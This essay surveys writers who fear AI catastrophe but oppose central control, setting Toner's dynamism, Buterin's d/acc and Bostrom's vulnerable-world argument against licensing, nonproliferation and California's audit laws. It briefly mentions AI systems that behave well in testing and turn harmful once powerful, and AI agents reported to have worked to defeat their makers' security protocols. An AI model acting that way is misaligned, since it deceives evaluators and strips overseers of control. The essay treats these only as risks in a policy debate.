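# The safety-minded case for decentralized adaptation to advanced AI

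## Writers who fear AI catastrophe but oppose central control

Defenders of decentralized adaptation think that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but they oppose control regimes, which handle the risk mainly by letting a central authority decide who may build or use powerful AI. They would rather see many companies, agencies, researchers and citizens notice dangers as they appear, build defences and correct mistakes.

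The central texts are by Helen Toner and Vitalik Buterin. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI and national security at Georgetown University, published essays in 2025 on dynamism and adaptation buffers. Dynamism is Virginia Postrel's word for a society of open-ended creation and correction. An adaptation buffer is the limited time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has argued since 2023 for d/acc, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people without central control.

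### Three kinds of catastrophe

Misuse means using AI to do serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or making a pathogen. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen recalls the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons that would kill nearly all humans. He thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now and expects AI to make them easier still.

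Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The stock example is a system that takes over the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. People who worry about loss of control tend to worry more about a subtler version, in which a system behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power.

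Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting, unaccountable power because it controls advanced AI. Buterin described a present-day hint of this danger in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. He said the Russian authorities let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or months later. Gradual disempowerment is a slower, related danger in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone staging a takeover.

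These dangers are connected. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could still do enormous damage if a Vladimir Putin or a doomsday cult directed it, so preventing loss of control would not remove the other two dangers. A licensing board or a single world project might stop a pathogen or a runaway system, but then become the small group with lasting power. Most of the dispute over central control is about how to weigh that trade-off.

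### What the advocates of control propose

Licensing became a prominent proposal in 2023, when a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a supervisory authority to enforce them, possibly by requiring licences to release or even train such models. They argued that improvements in AI can be unpredictable and hard to understand without intensive testing. A regulator who waits until models are public may therefore act too late.

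Nonproliferation, a term taken from nuclear weapons policy, means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Governments would do this with export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Officials could then watch the few remaining owners, which they could not do if everyone had these capabilities.

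Some advocates want fewer AI projects, perhaps only one. Toner (2025) reconstructs their reasoning in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. If a few leading projects came close to human-level AI without having solved the problem of controlling it, they could coordinate, and governments would have fewer projects to oversee. Buterin, who does not favour the idea, adds in its defence that somebody could actually press a kill switch and that rivals would have less reason to race.

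The most drastic proposal is a treaty or pause under which states agree to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. This is no longer a fringe idea, since the AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The statement appeared in a post about the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors.

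### Who belongs to the group

This group consists of writers who believe AI could cause a catastrophe of one of the three kinds but reject central control as the main and lasting answer. Writers who back a narrow export rule or a temporary emergency measure can still belong, since hardly anyone in this debate opposes every restriction.

Toner writes that catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing ends its makers did not intend) could be "game over for dynamism", and she also warns that people could use AI to take and keep power. She gives no probabilities for these risks. In her view, a society that handles the classic AI risks by massively concentrating power has not succeeded. In August 2023 she co-organized two workshops on how a licensing regime for AI could work, and the participants concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She does support some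 limited restrictions. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours she defended export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and she wants "some precautionary friction" before companies openly release their most advanced models. Neither measure would put one authority in charge of who may build AI.

In 2023, Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10 percent. In the 2024 interview he lowered it to 9 or perhaps 8 percent. He thought AI had advanced less from March 2023 to March 2024 than in the year before, and that the public and perhaps the companies had begun to take the risk seriously. His view of the pace is now dated, since Anthropic's June 2026 post reported that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. The 8 or 9 percent is therefore best read as his estimate at the time.

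His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, held a similar estimate and called it almost maximally inconvenient. Wiblin reasoned that the benefits of AI would justify pressing ahead if the risk were one in a thousand, and that the present path would be madness if it were one in two, but that neither conclusion follows at around one in ten. Buterin agreed and compared the problem to COVID. Nobody would have cared if the disease had been no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to close everything down if it had killed 45 percent of those infected. Buterin opposes central control because he also fears that putting all the power into one organisation would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". He takes that prospect as seriously as extinction, and he asks anyone who wants to delay AI what they would use the extra time for.

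Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also fit this description, though they start from economics. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* argues that once AI can do people's work, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in people, much as some oil-rich states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Today's power structures could then become permanent. Their remedy begins with technology that averts catastrophes "without requiring centralizing control". They argue that the most likely political response to a disaster is centralization that nobody can reverse, so those who fear centralization should work hardest to prevent disaster. Toner and Buterin stress this argument less. Drago and Laine refer to AI's "potentially catastrophic risk" but do not quantify it.

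Nielsen is harder to classify, though he is as convinced of the danger as any writer here. He calls a simple, cheap procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". He believes that under existing institutions people are likely to discover one some day, and that superintelligence would hasten the discovery. He guesses, with low confidence, that superintelligence will arrive one to three decades after 2024. He rejects both the accelerationists, whom he calls deniers of existential risk, and the pessimists who see no remedy except stopping. He proposes "coceleration", which means accelerating safety and capabilities together, with much of the safety spread through society and its environment and only part of it inside the AI systems.

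But Nielsen concedes, as the others mostly do not, that some recipes for ruin may be "dominant", meaning that no defence works against them. His fanciful example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on the earth's surface; a more plausible one is a self-replicating nanomachine that is easy to create and hard to stop. Against such a recipe, he writes, the only protection may be to suppress the branch of science that leads to it. Someone would have to enforce that suppression, so Nielsen belongs to this group as long as defences can keep up, but beyond that point his own reasoning brings him closer to the advocates of control.

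Of these writers, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, most clearly opposes central control. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is a direct reply to the licensing white paper. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will be used harmlessly, so regulators who want safe models must confine the public to narrow services while a few insiders keep the full version. He warned that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the insiders will gain an advantage over everyone else, including governments, and outsiders will bribe, steal or fight to get it. He proposed that governments regulate what people do with AI but not the training of models.

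Howard belongs in this group only because he fears concentration of power. He thinks very powerful AI in few hands could destroy society, but he was calm about the other two dangers. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, allowed that recent advances might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this should be a global priority. About six weeks later Howard wrote "We have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at under 1 percent. He also held that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them, a premise that leaves little room for loss of control. He has not moved toward restraint since. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a thread from June of that year in which Howard says that nobody should try to slow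 AI's self-improvement and that "we should open it up and democratize it as much as possible". Toner and Buterin are each more helpful than Howard on how a decentralized society would survive an engineered plague.

Two well-known camps do not belong in this group. Effective accelerationists, a loose movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, also dislike central control, but by Nielsen's account they mostly deny or minimize the existential risk (he admits the description is coarse). Toner also disagrees with them because she counts human agency as a core part of dynamism, so a vibrant economy of machines with people dead or powerless would not qualify. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors take all three catastrophes seriously, but their 2025 strategy for superintelligence relies on nonproliferation as well as deterrence between rival states. Unlike deterrence,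 keeping dangerous AI from most of the world for good requires a central authority.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are a borderline case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remain tools that people can and should control. They mean the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Some readers took "normal" to mean predictable or trivial, and Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

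The prediction depends on distinguishing AI methods from their applications and adoption. A new method can appear suddenly, but turning it into products and reorganizing firms and habits around them takes much longer. Factory owners waited nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station for electricity's productivity gains because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades too, which would give institutions time to adjust.

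Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that this growth must lead to disaster. Capability has to turn into power before people can lose control, and they think people can prevent that by auditing and monitoring systems, giving them only the access they need, and building in fail-safes. Believers in superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on making it share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

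They call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of striking the earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or miss, and better measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no observation will reveal in advance whether it will happen. They decline to put a probability on AI catastrophe because nobody has a class of similar past events or a precise model from which to derive one.

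*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts that "AI poses misuse risks" and singles out schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended against cyberattack, but it argues that central control is not worthwhile. Enriched uranium gave nuclear inspectors a physical bottleneck, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known, and the paper estimates that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Restriction would gain only those months, and because it relies on a single barrier, one leak or a cheaper training method could undo it. The paper instead favors resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, through measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and paid searches for software flaws.

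They therefore count as opponents of central control. They count as fearing catastrophe from misuse, with reservations, but not from loss of control. Narayanan's slides on the same work, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up readiness for catastrophic risks this way: "We have work to do but we’re on track." Few people who fear a runaway superintelligence would agree. Narayanan and his coauthor acknowledge that some of the measures they favor, including open release of models, would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared, and they ask policymakers to pursue these measures cautiously and stay ready to change course.

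Daniel Kokotajlo is a borderline case in the opposite direction. He passes the danger test on every count but fails the control test because he wants international governance of the most advanced AI. A former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, he did much, by Toner's account, to make concentration of power a recognized concern among people who work on AI safety. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that human control will suffice for systems that do not share human aims. He shares the group's fear of a few people holding too much power but doubts that dispersing power can deal with a rogue superintelligence.

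The disagreement with Kokotajlo exposes a difficulty for everyone who fears that AI may cause a catastrophe but opposes central control. They trust society to correct its mistakes after making them, but people usually have to survive an error to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor can trust gradual correction more easily because they expect to have decades to practise it. Toner, Buterin and Nielsen do not claim to have that long. Toner imagines safety advocates objecting that dynamism "doesn't help you if all the humans are dead", and answers that she does not disagree.

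## Dynamism and stasis

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, proposed a new way to sort political disputes, by whether each side favours stasis or dynamism. Her website describes stasis as a controlled, uniform society that changes only with a central authority's permission. Opponents of free trade in the 1990s included people on the right worried about national sovereignty and people on the left worried about social justice, and Postrel put them on the same side because both wanted stasis. Her own side favours dynamism, in which people working under predictable rules produce progress that nobody can predict.

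A passage from the book, reproduced on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2021), divides stasists into reactionaries, who want rules that ban change, and technocrats, who want rules that control its outcomes. Advocates of AI licensing resemble the technocrats, since they generally want AI to advance under supervision.

Dynamists want rules too. Postrel's complaint is about rules that are detailed, compulsory for everyone and slow to admit anything new. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, an article she drew from the book, she lists five things that dynamist rules do instead:

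1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. New York's regulators ignored that knowledge in 1966, when they told the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon to pass a test in styles his customers had abandoned.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container carries chainsaws as easily as Barbie dolls.
3. They permit credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments. Two people with the right skills will not open a button factory together if no court will enforce their 60-40 split.
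4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Toyota learned to change the dies on a press in three minutes, and American carmakers had to rethink their own factories.
5. They set up a framework in which people can create nested, competing sets of more specific rules. Universities choose their own curfews and degree requirements, and a student who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

The rule about nested frameworks allows very strict rules at lower levels, which Postrel accepts as long as people can leave. She has no objection to McDonald's making its menus identical everywhere, for example, because customers can eat somewhere else.

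### Toner's four charges

Toner read the book on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian who writes on AI policy. In May 2025 she published an essay applying it to AI, titled *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* on her Substack and *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* elsewhere. She thought critics of the AI safety community had been making the wrong accusations. They called its members anti-technology, though the people she knew were early adopters and enthusiasts for the industrial revolution. They also called members "safetyists" who want to remove all risk from life, though the community is fond of bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

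Toner thinks Postrel's distinction comes closer to what annoys the critics. She does not consider AI safety inherently stasist, but thinks some policies its advocates favour are quite stasist and that the community can have a stasist "vibe". Besides Nick Bostrom's argument that civilization may need worldwide surveillance to survive some inventions, she gives four examples.

One is the assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects, and ideally only one. A 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, concluded that safety improves with fewer teams and with less enmity between them. Toner says the assumption went unquestioned for a long time. Another is nonproliferation, which she had criticized a month earlier in her essay on adaptation buffers.

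Licensing has the most eventful history of these examples. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that started the 2023 licensing push, offered licences as one option among several. Toner recalls that policy people focused on existential risk still treated licensing as their standard recommendation for months, so her criticism applies more to the paper's readers than to its text. The push soon faded, and her workshops that August found licensing unworkable at the time. This is a separate objection from stasis, because even a competently run licensing regime could make everyone with a new idea justify it to a board first. If licensing became workable, Toner would have to weigh that loss of freedom against whatever harm the licences prevented.

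Toner's last example is the habit, in some AI safety circles, of asking people for their "theory of victory", the end state they are aiming for. She doesn't object to planning backwards from a goal, but she dislikes fixing on a single prescribed outcome. She reports that the vast majority of the theories she has heard involve one project building human-level AI, whether an international body, an American programme or "the good AI lab". Their proponents usually put off asking what should happen after that project wins. In practice, asking for a theory of victory tends to bring back the preference for fewer projects.

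Forethought, a research group, takes a middle position. It agrees that aiming at a narrow conception of an ideal society would be a mistake, but it thinks solving problems piecemeal would be too. It proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that may not know its final destination but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer toward a good one. Toner is closer to this than her complaint suggests. She hopes for a new equilibrium that allows decentralized experiment and risk-taking, and she expects it to look as different from today's system as today's looks from feudalism. Like viatopia, this is a condition to aim for on the way to an unknown future. She does not claim to know how to reach it, and writes of solutions that she doesn't "really have them".

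### Why Toner adds human agency

Postrel's five rules refer to individuals rather than human beings. Postrel also praises contract law, in the words of the legal scholar Richard Epstein, for dealing with an abstract A and B of no known nationality, age, race or sex. A and B could be AI systems under that description. Companies run entirely by machines could act on their own knowledge, make binding contracts, criticize one another's products and set up competing codes of conduct, so all five rules could hold in an economy where no person had any say.

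Toner's condition that humans keep their agency closes this gap. She admits that Postrel does not write about agency directly, but infers from the book that Postrel would not celebrate a world in which rich corporations create and compete while most people cannot take part. Toner rules out a world run by AI for the same reason. In a footnote, she adds that dynamism without this condition leads to what the effective accelerationists want, or to what Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children". She considers that future much easier to achieve and much less appealing.

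Postrel's rules govern a process and, as she puts it, "do not dictate results", but Toner's amendment adds a condition on the result. If people lost influence step by step because customers and employers freely preferred machines, nobody would have broken any of Postrel's rules. Yet Toner lists humans gradually ceding their ability to steer their own destiny among the threats to a dynamist future, so she has to accept some limit on where free competition may lead. Her essay leaves open who would set that limit, which is an awkward gap in an argument against central control.

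### The five rules applied to AI policy

Transparency laws fit Postrel's rules well. Toner says they give people better information to act on, make commitments easier and help critics. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report specified critical incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Each developer writes its own framework and then has to comply with it. Postrel quotes a similar principle from the technology writer Esther Dyson, who wanted online providers to label themselves honestly and then do what they promise. The weakness is that a company can promise little and so have little to comply with.

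Whistleblower protection lets employees act on knowledge that regulators lack, and it protects criticism. But it can conflict with the rule on commitments, because a law that protects a disclosure may override a confidentiality agreement the employee signed. Postrel dislikes laws that override contracts, such as the federal ban on age discrimination, which stopped universities from holding professors to a mandatory retirement age. Toner places whistleblower protection beside transparency and does not discuss the conflict, and Postrel does not rank her rules in a way that would resolve it.

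Open-weight release also serves several of the rules. Toner points out that it lets users act on their own knowledge and lets outsiders test and criticize a model. A downloaded model could also be seen as a generic unit like the shipping container, since people can build it into things its designers never imagined. But Postrel's competing frameworks work because people can leave one for another, and nobody can opt out of a pathogen that a stranger designed with a downloaded model. The friction Toner wants before companies openly release frontier models would address this danger. She calls this friction a narrow exception and does not derive it from the rules.

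Mandatory licensing fares worst because developers would have to persuade officials before acting on what they know, established firms would face fewer rivals, and everyone would live under one set of standards. It does help with commitments, because a licence holder's duties are public and enforceable.

Postrel's case against licensing hairdressers applies only partly to AI. She argues that hairdressers and their customers know their own circumstances better than any regulator. AI developers may well know their models better than officials do, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer. Postrel also writes that nobody should have the privilege of "conducting experiments insulated from the effects of failure". An AI company has that privilege when strangers bear most of the damage, so the rule on feedback supports some outside check on AI companies, even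 if it does not support licensing them.

Third-party audits can be dynamist or stasist depending on how a government arranges them. Toner likes them because they help make commitments credible and could form one of Postrel's nested frameworks. Postrel approves of a voluntary version, the "trustmarks" that early websites could display to show which audited privacy standards they met. A compulsory audit against state standards by a state-licensed auditor would be closer to Sassoon's test.

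### California's audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires audits, although a CBS News headline described laws "requiring independent audits". The final text of SB 813, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

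SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the results. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant evidence, but not conclusive proof, that it behaved well.

AB 1405 puts its obligations on auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit, which checks the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, without registering with the state, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Registration is much less burdensome than an examination. Applicants submit their certifications, a description of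 their services and a written operating procedure, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

By Postrel's rules, these are dynamist laws. Developers keep their freedom to build, and the duties on auditors make a company's claim to have passed an audit more credible. An early draft of SB 813 fit her rule on nested frameworks even better. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which includes the bill's successive versions, shows that the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models, each under its own plan for reducing risk. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Developers could have chosen among the competing certifiers' rules, but the legal protection would also have given them a reason to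 look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped both the certifiers and the presumption.

The voluntary arrangement quickly came under pressure. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which mentions AI agents that worked to defeat their makers' security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. He moved the deadlines for setting up the audit system earlier and asked a group of experts for stronger measures.

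Their recommendations came out on November 18. The group wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the governor's release in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, officials could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its successors. None of this is law, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

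Some of the proposals would serve Postrel's rules better than the laws do. Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to criticize them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would make the criticism more independent but stop developers from choosing their auditors. The shutdown power is less stasist than a licence because it leaves companies free to experiment until something goes wrong, but it depends on officials noticing the trouble while a shutdown is still possible. A cap on AI-designed AI would be stasist by Postrel's definition, because developers could go only as far as an authority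 permitted.

The case should worry Toner a little, since she counts a third-party audit system among the dynamist measures. Once a state has defined an audit, registered the auditors and recognized the experts, a short amendment can make their approval compulsory. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) the day after the signing that the laws were only the first step toward audit requirements. People who fear a sudden emergency may see this as an advantage, because the state could tighten control quickly without first having to set up an audit system.

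### Whether "dynamism" rules anything out

Toner anticipates the complaint that dynamism is just another feel-good term like "human flourishing" or "democracy". She partly accepts this, but argues that Postrel's concept is more specific about its downsides, since decentralization brings messiness and risk-taking brings failures, whereas the other terms have only pleasant associations.

The five rules count against a single world project and against compulsory licences, both of which have serious defenders. But the rules are not weighted. A supporter of licensing could agree that all five describe a good society and still hold that, for frontier AI, enforceable commitments matter more than free entry. Toner could not refute this from the rules alone, and her own exception for frontier models depends on a similar judgement. Her stated aim is modest, however. She wants people to be able to believe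 both that some AI safety policies are stasist and that superhuman AI itself threatens a dynamist future.

### Mistakes that a society cannot survive

Postrel argues that people progress by trying things and recognizing their errors, and the errors she describes are mostly small. The commercial failures in *The Bonds of Life* are a paper towel that did not fit the usual rack, a coffee that customers could not microwave in its container, and a tissue with an off-putting name.

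Her liveliest example of failure comes from Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built in 1985. A few players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while another bought them for 100. They exploited price gaps like this one and quintupled the money supply overnight. Morningstar concluded that rule makers who think they have everything under control are almost never right. His conclusion is a good argument against trusting a central regulator, but it applies equally to a company that believes it has foreseen how its own AI could fail. Habitat could also recover from the mistake, and its programmers could ask the players the next day how they had done it.

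Postrel does discuss one danger that openness creates. Habitat's designers did not let residents add their own objects, because strangers' code would then have run on other people's computers. Morningstar thought this restriction was Habitat's great weakness, and he later worked on software that would allow "cooperation without vulnerability". Postrel shares his hope that better security can make openness safe, and Buterin's case for defensive technology has the same structure. But Habitat kept the restriction while nobody had the better software.

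Toner answers that society must first prevent the catastrophes that would end dynamism, but not by massively concentrating power. She does not say whether catastrophe or concentrated power would be worse. An advocate of control can object that people might one day recover their freedom from an overbearing government but could not recover from extinction. To rebut this, she would need to show that a regime armed with advanced AI would also be permanent. She names people using AI to take and keep power as a danger, but does not argue that their rule would be permanent.

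Toner's narrower measures, such as friction before open release and adaptation buffers, help when there is some warning of a danger and time to prepare. She doubts that many technologies are so dangerous that how society handles them makes no difference. If one were, neither Postrel's rules nor Toner's amendment would provide a remedy.

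## The vulnerable world argument and the replies to it

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what it would take to survive a technology that leaves no room for trial and error. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly through luck, and they cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

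Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have banned glass, but old panes would have remained for decades. Sooner or later hundreds of people, acting separately out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, would each have destroyed a city.

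### What the argument needs

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his case for stronger control rests on five claims:

1. If people keep inventing, they will at some point draw a black ball.
2. When they do, the world will still be in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.
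3. In that condition, devastation would be extremely likely.
4. Only extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance could protect civilization against black balls in general.
5. States would have to build both before the dangerous discovery, because afterwards there might be no time.

The vulnerable world hypothesis itself combines the first and third claims. According to the hypothesis, continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the default condition. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well below extinction because he thinks disasters of that size would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

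The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough to end it.

Bostrom also considers dangers other than individuals with terrible weapons. States might face a strong incentive to strike first, or millions of ordinary people might each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe, as with a much worse form of global warming. Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent a first strike and might even make one more likely, so he relies on global governance there. He counts among these dangers a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe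 system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

He supports his fourth claim by considering the alternatives. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Improving human motives would barely help if one remaining fanatic could do the damage. Secrecy cannot prevent independent rediscovery, and the threat of punishment would not deter people who are willing to die. He does recommend developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, an idea he proposed in 2002 and that Toner equates with defensive acceleration. But this would not solve the problem if protection remained much harder than destruction.

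Bostrom also describes a system of policing that might suffice, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers could question the wearer or send a drone. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Because the system would take many years to build and a blogger could publish a deadly recipe tomorrow, he suggests that states could develop the capability early and leave most of it unused. This part of his argument conflicts most directly with decentralized adaptation, which depends on noticing a danger and still having time to respond.

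Bostrom does not recommend the system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh. He says little about those considerations, which include the risk of despotism, but warns readers not to take his silence for dismissal. He would start with narrower steps, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and limiting the supply of synthetic DNA to a few closely monitored providers. He adds that such steps cover only some of the possible black balls.

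### A million people who could cause ruin

Suppose a million people are each able to destroy civilization, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any given year. The expected number of ruinous acts is then 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 percent, in a single year and 99.3 percent over fifty years.

Under these assumptions, only about five people in a million would make the attempt over the fifty years, which is consistent with Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Policing and hardening change the result in different ways.

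| What changes | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Each person is half as likely to try | 4.9% | 91.8% |
| Police stop 90% of attempts | 1.0% | 39% |
| Police stop 99% of attempts | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Police stop 90%, and hardened defences defeat 90% of the rest | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Hardening makes ruin so difficult that only 1,000 people can cause it | 0.01% | 0.5% |

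If police stopped nine attempts in ten, an excellent rate by ordinary standards, the fifty-year risk would still be 39 percent. To keep it below 1 percent on their own, they would have to stop about 99.8 percent of attempts, which is why Bostrom says that policing must be extreme. Such policing would also produce many false alarms. Each year, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about a thousand of the million. A real plotter would appear only about once a decade, so there would be about ten thousand false alarms for each one. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

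Hardening can make individual attempts fail even when policing misses them, so that two imperfect layers together protect as well as one nearly perfect layer. It can also raise the skill or money an attack requires, which reduces the number of people who could succeed.

A good barrier can also last better than good policing, because police must stop each new plotter, whereas a barrier that defeats a particular method stops everyone who uses it. Suppose a barrier has a 90 percent chance of working completely and a 10 percent chance of being useless. The fifty-year risk is then about 10 percent, compared with 39 percent if each attempt had its own 10 percent chance of getting through. But attackers can look for a different method, and each new method is another chance for the defences to fail.

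Neither policing nor hardening stays adequate if the technology keeps getting easier to use. With ten million people able to use it, police who stopped 99 percent of attempts would again leave a fifty-year risk of 39 percent. The same calculation applies to hardening.

### Toner on black balls and grey ones

Bostrom thanks Toner, among others, for comments on the paper, which she calls "probably my least favorite existential risk paper of all time". She concedes that a philosopher may have meant it as a neutral exploration. She objects partly to its influence, because she sees many parts of the AI safety community assuming that only top-down control can handle a sufficiently dangerous technology. When people ask what she would do about black balls instead, her answer has three parts.

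Her opening point, put crudely, is that if black balls are real, people are probably doomed anyway. This disputes Bostrom's remedy but not his hypothesis. He believes that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, while she apparently expects them to fail or never to exist. His own story of easy nuclear weapons gives her some support, because even his optimistic version ends with abandoned cities and summary executions. But people who are only probably doomed might well think it worthwhile to live under a control regime that raised their chance of survival from 5 percent to 20.

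Toner also objects that much thinking about AI safety concentrates on solutions to black balls and ignores the harm those solutions would do in a world without black balls. Her objection is compatible with all five of Bostrom's claims, because he offers a reason in favour of control but declines to give an overall verdict. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, so an overall verdict would require that probability and an estimate of the harm from the controls. Neither he nor Toner supplies those numbers. Her criticism therefore applies to readers who treat his argument as a settled case for control.

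Toner's remaining point is the most useful for policy. She thinks there may be some pure black balls, but probably also many mid-grey to dark-grey ones, whose danger depends on a range of social and technical factors. Treating all of those as black would be a mistake, in her view. She is disputing the claim that devastation would be extremely likely in today's world, at least for many of the technologies people worry about. Bostrom could answer that he already makes the danger depend on society, since a ball is black only while the default condition lasts. But the only social changes in his definition are much stronger policing, much stronger global governance and a drastic change in human motives. On Toner's view, ordinary improvements such as better hospitals or more careful companies can matter too. In the example above, reducing the number of capable people from a million to a thousand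 lowers the risk of ruin from near certainty to half a percent.

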